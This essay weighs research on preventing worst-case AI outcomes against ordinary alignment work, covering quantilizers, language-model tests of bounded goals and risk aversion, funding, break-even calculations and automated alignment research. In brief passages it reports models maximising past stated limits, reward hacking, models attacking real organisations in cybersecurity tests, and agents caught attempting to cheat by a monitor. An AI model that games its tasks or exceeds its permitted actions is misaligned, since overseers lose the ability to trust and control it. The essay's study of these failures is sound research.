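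The post *When to use quantilization* argues that the method is best where some actions are fairly common and also much better than average, and that imitating people tends to be better otherwise. It adds that in fully general tasks, even actions copied from people can have complicated later effects. According to MIRI, quantilizers also do badly when ordinary actions sometimes have extremely good or bad results, and when the system has to make many decisions. If a quantilizer makes 10,000 independent choices, each with a 1 in 10,000 risk of disaster, the chance of at least one disaster is about 63 per cent. For people making the same number of choices, each with a one in a million risk, it would be about 1 per cent.

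When a reader of Forethought's newsletter asked about quantilizers, one of the proposal's co-authors called them similar in spirit to cautious AIs and said that how to train a quantilizer is an open problem. Developers can easily build a rough version by having a language model generate a hundred answers and keeping the best. They lose some quality and pay for the 99 answers they throw away. The guarantee then covers only single answers, and a long task contains thousands of them.

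### Tests on language models

Language models have no explicit utility function, so developers have to describe a bounded goal in words or train the model towards it. Researchers have tried both.

Pihlakas and Kuriakose (2025), in *BioBlue*, described such goals in words to two language models in simple text simulations, with ten trials of 100 steps for each of four tests. One test was to harvest a renewable resource without exhausting it. Two were about homeostasis, which means keeping something within a healthy range, as the body does with its temperature. The first of these involved one quantity and the second involved several. The last test was to balance several goals with diminishing returns. At every step, the model saw the current state and a score that correctly fell when it overshot or levelled off when it had plenty.

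The models understood the goals and often behaved well for many steps. Some trials went well to the end, but in many the models began to ignore the healthy range and push a quantity up without limit, or pursued one goal and dropped the others. They usually did not recover. Pihlakas and Kuriakose don't think the models had just become confused, because the failures closely resembled the behaviour of a system that maximises one thing. A more mundane explanation is possible, since language models tend to continue whatever pattern already fills their transcript, and some of the models got stuck imitating their own earlier moves. Either way, telling these models about a ceiling did not reliably keep them below it, even when they were shown the correct score. The team did most of the work in early 2025 and tested only two models, so newer ones may do better.

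*Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Risk Aversion in Language Models* (Zhang, Okoroafor and colleagues, 2026) tests whether caution learned on small gambles carries over to enormous ones. This matters because developers can, in practice, train an AI only on small gambles. The team trained Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, to be cautious when the stakes were low, then gave it choices with astronomically high stakes, up to 98 orders of magnitude larger. Before training, the model chose the safe, cooperative option about 2 per cent of the time. Afterwards it did so 70 per cent of the time with the best method, a form of training on example answers, and 52 per cent with training on ranked pairs of answers. When the team instead added a fixed pattern to the model's internal activity while it ran, without retraining it, the model chose the safe option 39 per cent of the time.

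So the caution carried over a long way but not reliably, and an AI that gambled on 30 per cent of its chances to take over would still be dangerous. The model was also only answering text questions about gambles, and its answers had no consequences for it. The team got similar results with several other small models. They also trained a model to grade reasoning, which nearly always rated sensible caution above both no caution and too much. That is encouraging for the problem of the AI that steals $10, because developers would need to reward caution only up to a point.

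The training did not significantly lower scores on MMLU-Redux, a test of general knowledge. But tests like this contain no gambles, so a model could score just as well and still choose a sure 500 over a 90 per cent chance of 5,000.

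## Whether the effort belongs in ordinary alignment research

Testing whether an AI's caution carries over from small gambles to enormous ones takes time that researchers could have spent on making alignment succeed. A worst-case measure that doesn't affect a system's abilities can still be a poor choice if the people who developed it would have done more good on other work.

### Why alignment might come first

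Much of the danger that worst-case research addresses, including worker programs that suffer and destructive conflicts, starts with an AI that nobody controls. DiGiovanni notes that a controlled AI would leave people time to think, for instance about how to settle space without spreading misery. Most fail-safes would be unnecessary if alignment research succeeded completely, and everyone may still die even if a fail-safe works.

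Gloor accepted part of this in the comments under *An introduction to worst-case AI safety*. He wrote that if most of the expected harm came from misaligned AI, people who want to prevent vast suffering should just work on the top priorities in alignment. He doesn't take that view, because he worries most about near misses.

Another reader of the same essay argued that one method can serve many goals. The same search algorithm handles unrelated queries, and a routine that sorts numbers can also sort words. Alignment methods might likewise work whatever the goal.

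Baumann agrees that alignment is general-purpose. Developers could in principle align an AI with the goal of preventing vast suffering, and the two kinds of research would then be nearly the same. But he expects them to choose human values or some commercial aim instead. The case for doing this work within ordinary alignment research is stronger for tools that don't depend on the choice of goal. A method for finding out what a model has learned, for example, should help against cruelty as much as against deception.

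Some worst-case research has also been useful to ordinary alignment research. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Annual Review & Fundraiser 2025* (2025), its staff collaborated on the original emergent misalignment paper, which OpenAI, Anthropic and many others followed up. The Center's staff also led research on inoculation prompting, in which developers add a request for the bad behaviour to the training examples so that the model learns to behave badly when asked and not in general. The Center reports that Anthropic found the technique effective against reward hacking, a kind of cheating, and against the wider misalignment that can follow from it.

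Other projects overlap less with ordinary alignment research, and the people who could do them are scarce. By a rough count in late 2025, about 600 people worked full time on technical AI safety and another 500 on policy, advocacy and similar work. The true numbers are probably higher, because the count leaves out safety researchers at organisations that don't call themselves safety organisations. Parmy Olson's Bloomberg column *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t* (2026) suggested that the people focused on making AI safe might fit on a single transatlantic flight. Beginners are easier to find. Research training programmes expected 2,000 to 2,500 people to finish in 2026, and many accept fewer than 3 per cent of applicants. The shortage seems to be of experienced people who can run a project, and alignment research loses a good deal when one of them leaves.

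### The striking coincidence

Baumann grants that an aligned AI may, all things considered, be less likely to cause vast suffering than a misaligned one. But alignment researchers choose their work for its chance of making AI do what people want, and he thinks it would be "a striking coincidence" if the same work were also the most effective way to prevent vast suffering. He likewise says that worst-case research is unlikely to be the best way to achieve alignment.

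This gives someone who cares only about vast suffering a reason to think there is a better option than alignment work, but it doesn't show how much better. If the best alignment project reduced the risk of vast suffering 95 per cent as much as the best targeted project, and reduced extinction risk far more, hardly anyone would have reason to choose the targeted one. The gap is large only if there are good targeted projects that nobody is doing.

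Baumann thought in 2018 that worst-case AI safety was neglected, since most people in AI safety worked on alignment. He added that present neglect is not enough to justify working on a subject. If many people will take it up later, someone who starts early may only produce results sooner that the later researchers would have found anyway. He expected many people to take up alignment because of commercial pressure, but doubted that work to prevent vast suffering would become mainstream.

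DiGiovanni thinks preventing the worst outcomes may require only rough influence over what an AI prefers and how it makes decisions, which is another reason to expect good targeted projects. He adds that the problems these projects address must be hard or obscure enough that ordinary researchers won't solve them anyway. A problem can also be less neglected than it looks if people are working on it for other reasons. His example is political polarisation, which arguably makes vast suffering more likely and which many people try to reduce because they want better government.

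### People and money

Baumann's forecast has held up so far. The number of people in technical AI safety grew by about 21 per cent a year between 2010 and 2025. The Center on Long-Term Risk, the main group working on worst outcomes, still listed only nine staff on its *Team* page in November 2026, six of them researchers, along with four research affiliates. Others in the field include the Center for Reducing Suffering, which works on ethics and political institutions, and a few people elsewhere who study threats and bargaining. But the Center on Long-Term Risk's six researchers equal only 1 per cent of the 600 people in technical AI safety, and tripling them would raise that to 3 per cent.

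Coefficient Giving, the largest philanthropic funder of AI safety, gave about $400 million to the field in 2025 and expected to give about $1 billion in 2026. The Center on Long-Term Risk sought $400,000 to complete its 2026 budget, a thousandth of Coefficient's 2025 total. Worst-case and ordinary safety research share some donors. The Center's *Transparency* page lists Coefficient and Macroscopic Ventures among its funders, and both also fund ordinary safety research.

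Funding may soon be less of a constraint. In Semafor's *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, Coefficient's chief executive said that new giving could reach around $40 billion a year if Anthropic and OpenAI went public and the new donors spent 10 per cent of their assets annually. Most of that would presumably go to other causes, but even a small part would be large compared with today's safety budgets.

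According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Summer Update 2026*, its research on safe Pareto improvements is "bottlenecked by our very limited capacity", and it ran a four-week online course in August partly to find people it could hire. The ideal recruit knows game theory and how companies train AI systems, and alignment teams want many of the same people.

### Gloor's case for doing both

By 2023, Gloor thought it was a mistake for people who fear vast suffering to ask whether alignment research is good or bad overall. It arguably makes some of the worst outcomes, such as near misses, more likely and others less likely. He also expected the risks to differ greatly between methods, so an AI that does one limited job for its makers might be much safer in this respect than one that learns human values in general.

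He found it hard even to say what to compare alignment research with, since companies would try to align their systems even if everyone who does it out of concern for the world stopped. Baumann had made a similar point in a comment under his own essay. Given the work already under way, an extra researcher might turn a hopeless attempt into a near miss, or a near miss into a success.

Gloor concluded that alignment work probably has a smaller net effect on the worst outcomes than work aimed directly at them, because the direction of its effect is so uncertain. This doesn't quite follow. Suppose an alignment project either cuts or raises the chance of a worst outcome by 0.003 percentage points, and a targeted project reliably cuts it by 0.001 points. If the alignment project has a 60 per cent chance of helping, its average effect is a cut of 0.0006 points, less than the targeted project's.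 If it has a 75 per cent chance, the average cut is 0.0015 points, more than the targeted project's. Gloor's conclusion holds only if the chances of helping and harming are close to even, or the effects of alignment work are modest in both directions.

Gloor proposed a package of projects that aims at successful alignment and also reduces the risk of vast suffering overall. If each alignment project raises the chance of a worst outcome by 0.0005 points, and each project targeted at preventing such outcomes cuts it by 0.001, then one targeted project cancels the side effect of two alignment projects. With a hundred alignment projects for every targeted one, roughly the present ratio of researchers, the package leaves the risk unchanged only if the side effect of each alignment project is 50 times smaller, at 0.00001 points. Gloor thought this approach suits cases where the targeted measures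 will work reasonably well when they matter, and where more study is unlikely to settle whether the side effect is good or bad. He would treat economic growth the same way, promoting it while guarding against the chance that it speeds up AI too much.

Daniel's *Why S-risks are the worst existential risks, and how to prevent them* had also presented work on very bad futures as a complement to work on extinction, which had received most of the attention. Gloor went further by asking who should do this work. He and his colleagues took up the subject because the stakes seemed overwhelming, not because of their knowledge of AI systems, but the most promising measures often depend on how developers design and train those systems. The Center had started working with language models, but he still saw a significant gap between the most experienced people in his community and those in alignment. Four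 of the Center's six researchers now do empirical work, so the gap has probably narrowed.

Gloor asked alignment researchers who enjoy thinking about the big picture to give some of their attention to the worst outcomes, which would take much less effort away from alignment than a change of career. He conceded that it might be too early to design good safeguards, because nobody knows what the most powerful systems will look like, but he thought alignment researchers would be the first to notice when that changed. He also warned that people usually approach the subject by searching for the most terrible things that could happen and then for reasons why they might, which is likely to make them overestimate the chances.

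### How bad a worst outcome would have to be

A break-even calculation can compare alignment research with work on fail-safes. Suppose success has a badness of 0, an ordinary failure such as extinction has a badness of 1, and a worst outcome has a badness of *d*. Suppose also, using invented figures, that one researcher working on alignment would cut the chance of ordinary failure by 0.01 percentage points, while the same researcher working on fail-safes would shift 0.001 percentage points of probability from worst outcomes to ordinary failures.

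The alignment work prevents 0.01 × 1 = 0.01 units of expected harm. The worst-case work prevents 0.001 × (*d* − 1), where *d* is the harm of a worst-case outcome, because an ordinary failure still does 1 unit of harm. Worst-case work therefore does more good when *d* is above 11. If the fail-safe also weakens oversight or value learning enough to raise the probability of ordinary failure by 0.005, it has to prevent more than 0.015 units to do more good, so *d* must be above 16.

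Alignment work may also change the chance of a worst outcome. Suppose it cuts that chance by *b*, and the prevented outcomes become successes. Its benefit is then 0.01 + *b* × *d*, and worst-case work does more good only if *d* is greater than 0.011 / (0.001 − *b*). A negative *b* means that alignment work makes worst outcomes more likely, as it would if it mostly produced near misses.

| What the alignment work does to the chance of a worst outcome | Worst-case work does more good if |
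|---|---|
| Raises it by 0.0005 points | *d* is above about 7 |
| Leaves it unchanged | *d* is above 11 |
| Cuts it by 0.0005 points | *d* is above 22 |
| Cuts it by 0.0009 points | *d* is above 110 |
| Cuts it by 0.001 points or more | Never |

In the last row, alignment work prevents worst outcomes at least as well as fail-safe work does, so no moral view can favour the fail-safe. This would be true if worst outcomes were a fixed share of all failures, about one in eleven, and alignment work prevented every kind of failure equally well. If they were one failure in 1,000, alignment work would cut them by only about 0.00001 points and the threshold would stay near 11. The argument that solving alignment removes most of the danger is therefore weak evidence about the value of one more researcher, who won't solve alignment alone.

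The invented figures also overstate the case for worst-case work if worst outcomes are as rare as in the earlier example about process feedback, where the chance of failure is 40 per cent and the chance of a worst outcome is 0.04 per cent. Cutting the chance of a worst outcome by 0.001 percentage points removes a fortieth of that risk, while cutting the chance of failure by 0.01 points removes only one part in 4,000. The calculation therefore assumes that the worst-case researcher is 100 times as effective in proportion to the problem. If both researchers were equally effective in proportion, the fail-safe would convert only 0.00001 points, and *d* would have to be above 1,001.

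Neglect might supply that factor of 100. A common rule of thumb is that each doubling of effort reduces a problem by the same proportion, so a newcomer matters less the more people already work on it. With 100 alignment researchers for every worst-case researcher, a newcomer to the smaller group would reduce its problem by a proportion about 100 times as large, which brings the threshold back to about 11. But the rule overstates what a newcomer adds to a small field. Six people may be too few to make steady progress, and nobody can yet test whether a fail-safe would work in the systems that matter. The ratio also overstates the neglect if some of the 600 alignment researchers do work that also prevents the worst outcomes.

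### How moral views set the threshold

People who agree on every probability can still disagree about *d*, because it depends on what makes a future good or bad. For a classical utilitarian, if the worst outcome contained as much suffering as success contains happiness, it would be as far below extinction as success is above it, and *d* would be 2. For *d* to reach 11, the worst outcome would need ten times that much suffering.

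Others would set *d* far higher. DiGiovanni surveys suffering-focused views on which more suffering is acceptable only if it brings much greater benefits. Someone who gives suffering 100 times the weight of happiness, for example, would put *d* at 101 in the same case. Some negative utilitarians hold that no amount of happiness makes up for the worst suffering, and for them no finite *d* is high enough. DiGiovanni also describes the Asymmetry, the view that creating a miserable life is bad but creating a happy one is at best neutral. On that view, extinction is mainly a loss to the people alive at the time, while a worst outcome might contain billions of times as many victims.

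Even people who weigh happiness and suffering equally have a reason to put *d* above 2. Gloor suggests that a terrible future could hold more badness than a wonderful one could hold goodness. Many people want a good life to include freedom, variety and contact with reality, while a terrible life can be repetitive, confined and illusory, which makes it easier to create and copy. However, he thought there was less than a 10 per cent chance that a year of careful study would find the future bad on balance by classical utilitarian standards.

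Someone who is unsure which moral view is right might average them. If they give a 90 per cent chance to a view on which *d* is 2 and a 10 per cent chance to one on which it is 1,001, the average is about 102. That result depends mostly on a view they think is probably wrong, and it assumes that both views measure badness on the same scale, which philosophers dispute. DiGiovanni argues more modestly that severe suffering is bad on most moral views, while they differ on what is good, so preventing severe suffering is a reasonably safe choice for someone who is undecided.

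Gloor also argues that people who hope for a large and happy future owe something to those who fear a terrible one, just as parents who want many children must take reasonable precautions against any of them being predictably miserable. This argument supports precautions that take few resources, whatever the value of *d*, but it wouldn't justify taking many people away from alignment.

Uncertainty can also favour alignment. DiGiovanni describes an argument for keeping options open, which he attributes to the philosopher William MacAskill. If people survive, they can spend a long time working out what matters and then act on it, even if the answer turns out to be preventing suffering. Preventing extinction might therefore be the better choice today even for someone whose current best guess is that suffering matters most.

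One reply, which DiGiovanni reports, is that vast suffering usually means people have also lost control. An AI that takes power from people ends their deliberation even if it doesn't kill them. Without such an AI, people might still settle distant stars before they had finished deliberating, and the settlements would then be too far apart to agree on anything.

The reply shows that extinction isn't the only way to lose the option, but it adds little to the case for a fail-safe, because turning a worst outcome into extinction spares the victims without giving anyone the chance to reflect. Suppose losing that chance adds 1 to the badness of both ordinary failure and worst outcomes. Alignment work then reduces expected badness by 0.02 in the original example, the fail-safe still reduces it by 0.001 × (*d* − 1), and the threshold for *d* rises from 11 to 21. The reply better supports measures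 that leave people in control, such as a surrogate goal in an aligned AI, or keeping a cruel dictator from getting the technology.

### When AI does some of the research

All these comparisons assume that researchers are scarce, but some alignment research no longer needs many of them. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) examined whether language models could speed up work on overseeing systems smarter than people. Anthropic's agents proposed and tested ways to train a strong model using a weaker model's supervision, and the company says they outperformed human researchers on the problem.

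In August 2026, Anthropic reported on a broader test covering ten kinds of alignment failure, including deception, flattery and violations of privacy. Agents running on Claude searched the literature, proposed a training method, applied it to a small model, measured the result on public benchmarks and tried again. Across the ten failures, they closed between 26 and 96 per cent of the gap to a perfect score. The best methods also worked on tests the agents had not seen, and on models up to 4.7 times larger.

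Anthropic compared the agents with 28 human safety researchers, who had up to eight hours each. On deception, the agents closed 85 per cent of the gap on average, and six experienced researchers closed 20 per cent. But the humans could not revise their proposals after seeing results, while the agents made more than 150 attempts in one run. Anthropic doesn't regard this as a direct comparison. The agents also mostly refined known ideas. On flattery, 98 per cent of their proposals used a single published technique.

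In a further test, agents running on Claude Sonnet 5 tried to align an early version of a more capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, that had not yet had most of its usual alignment training. After 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, they had closed 65 per cent of the gap, compared with 72 per cent for the released model. Their best method used just over 2,000 training examples.

If automated effort adds to the human effort on alignment, each additional alignment researcher makes less difference. Suppose agents bring the total to ten times its present level, and the rule about doublings still holds. One more alignment researcher then cuts ordinary failure by 0.001 points instead of 0.01. If worst-case research gets no such help, its threshold falls from 11 to 2, which even a classical utilitarian might accept. If agents help both fields equally, the threshold stays at 11. It also stays at 11 if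 the agents need people to direct them, because each new alignment researcher would then direct a team of agents.

Agents are likely to help ordinary alignment research first, since they improve whatever a benchmark measures. Anthropic says that some failures may be too rare or too new for any benchmark to exist, and outcomes worse than extinction are an extreme example. Even for ordinary failures, a good score can mislead. After its models attacked real organisations during cybersecurity tests, Anthropic admitted that its pre-release audits had not warned it of misalignment that severe. A monitor also found the agents attempting to cheat in 39 of about 1,600 transcripts.

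The Center on Long-Term Risk is building a benchmark that tests how well models understand and reason about safe Pareto improvements, to help automate some of its research. It has also begun to test whether models make hasty commitments that would rule out such agreements, and it has narrowed its work on model traits to malevolence. Writing a good test of any of these takes a few people who know the subject well, and agents can then run hundreds of experiments with it. A small group with the Center's expertise would then be more valuable than its size suggests, and it would take very few people away from alignment.
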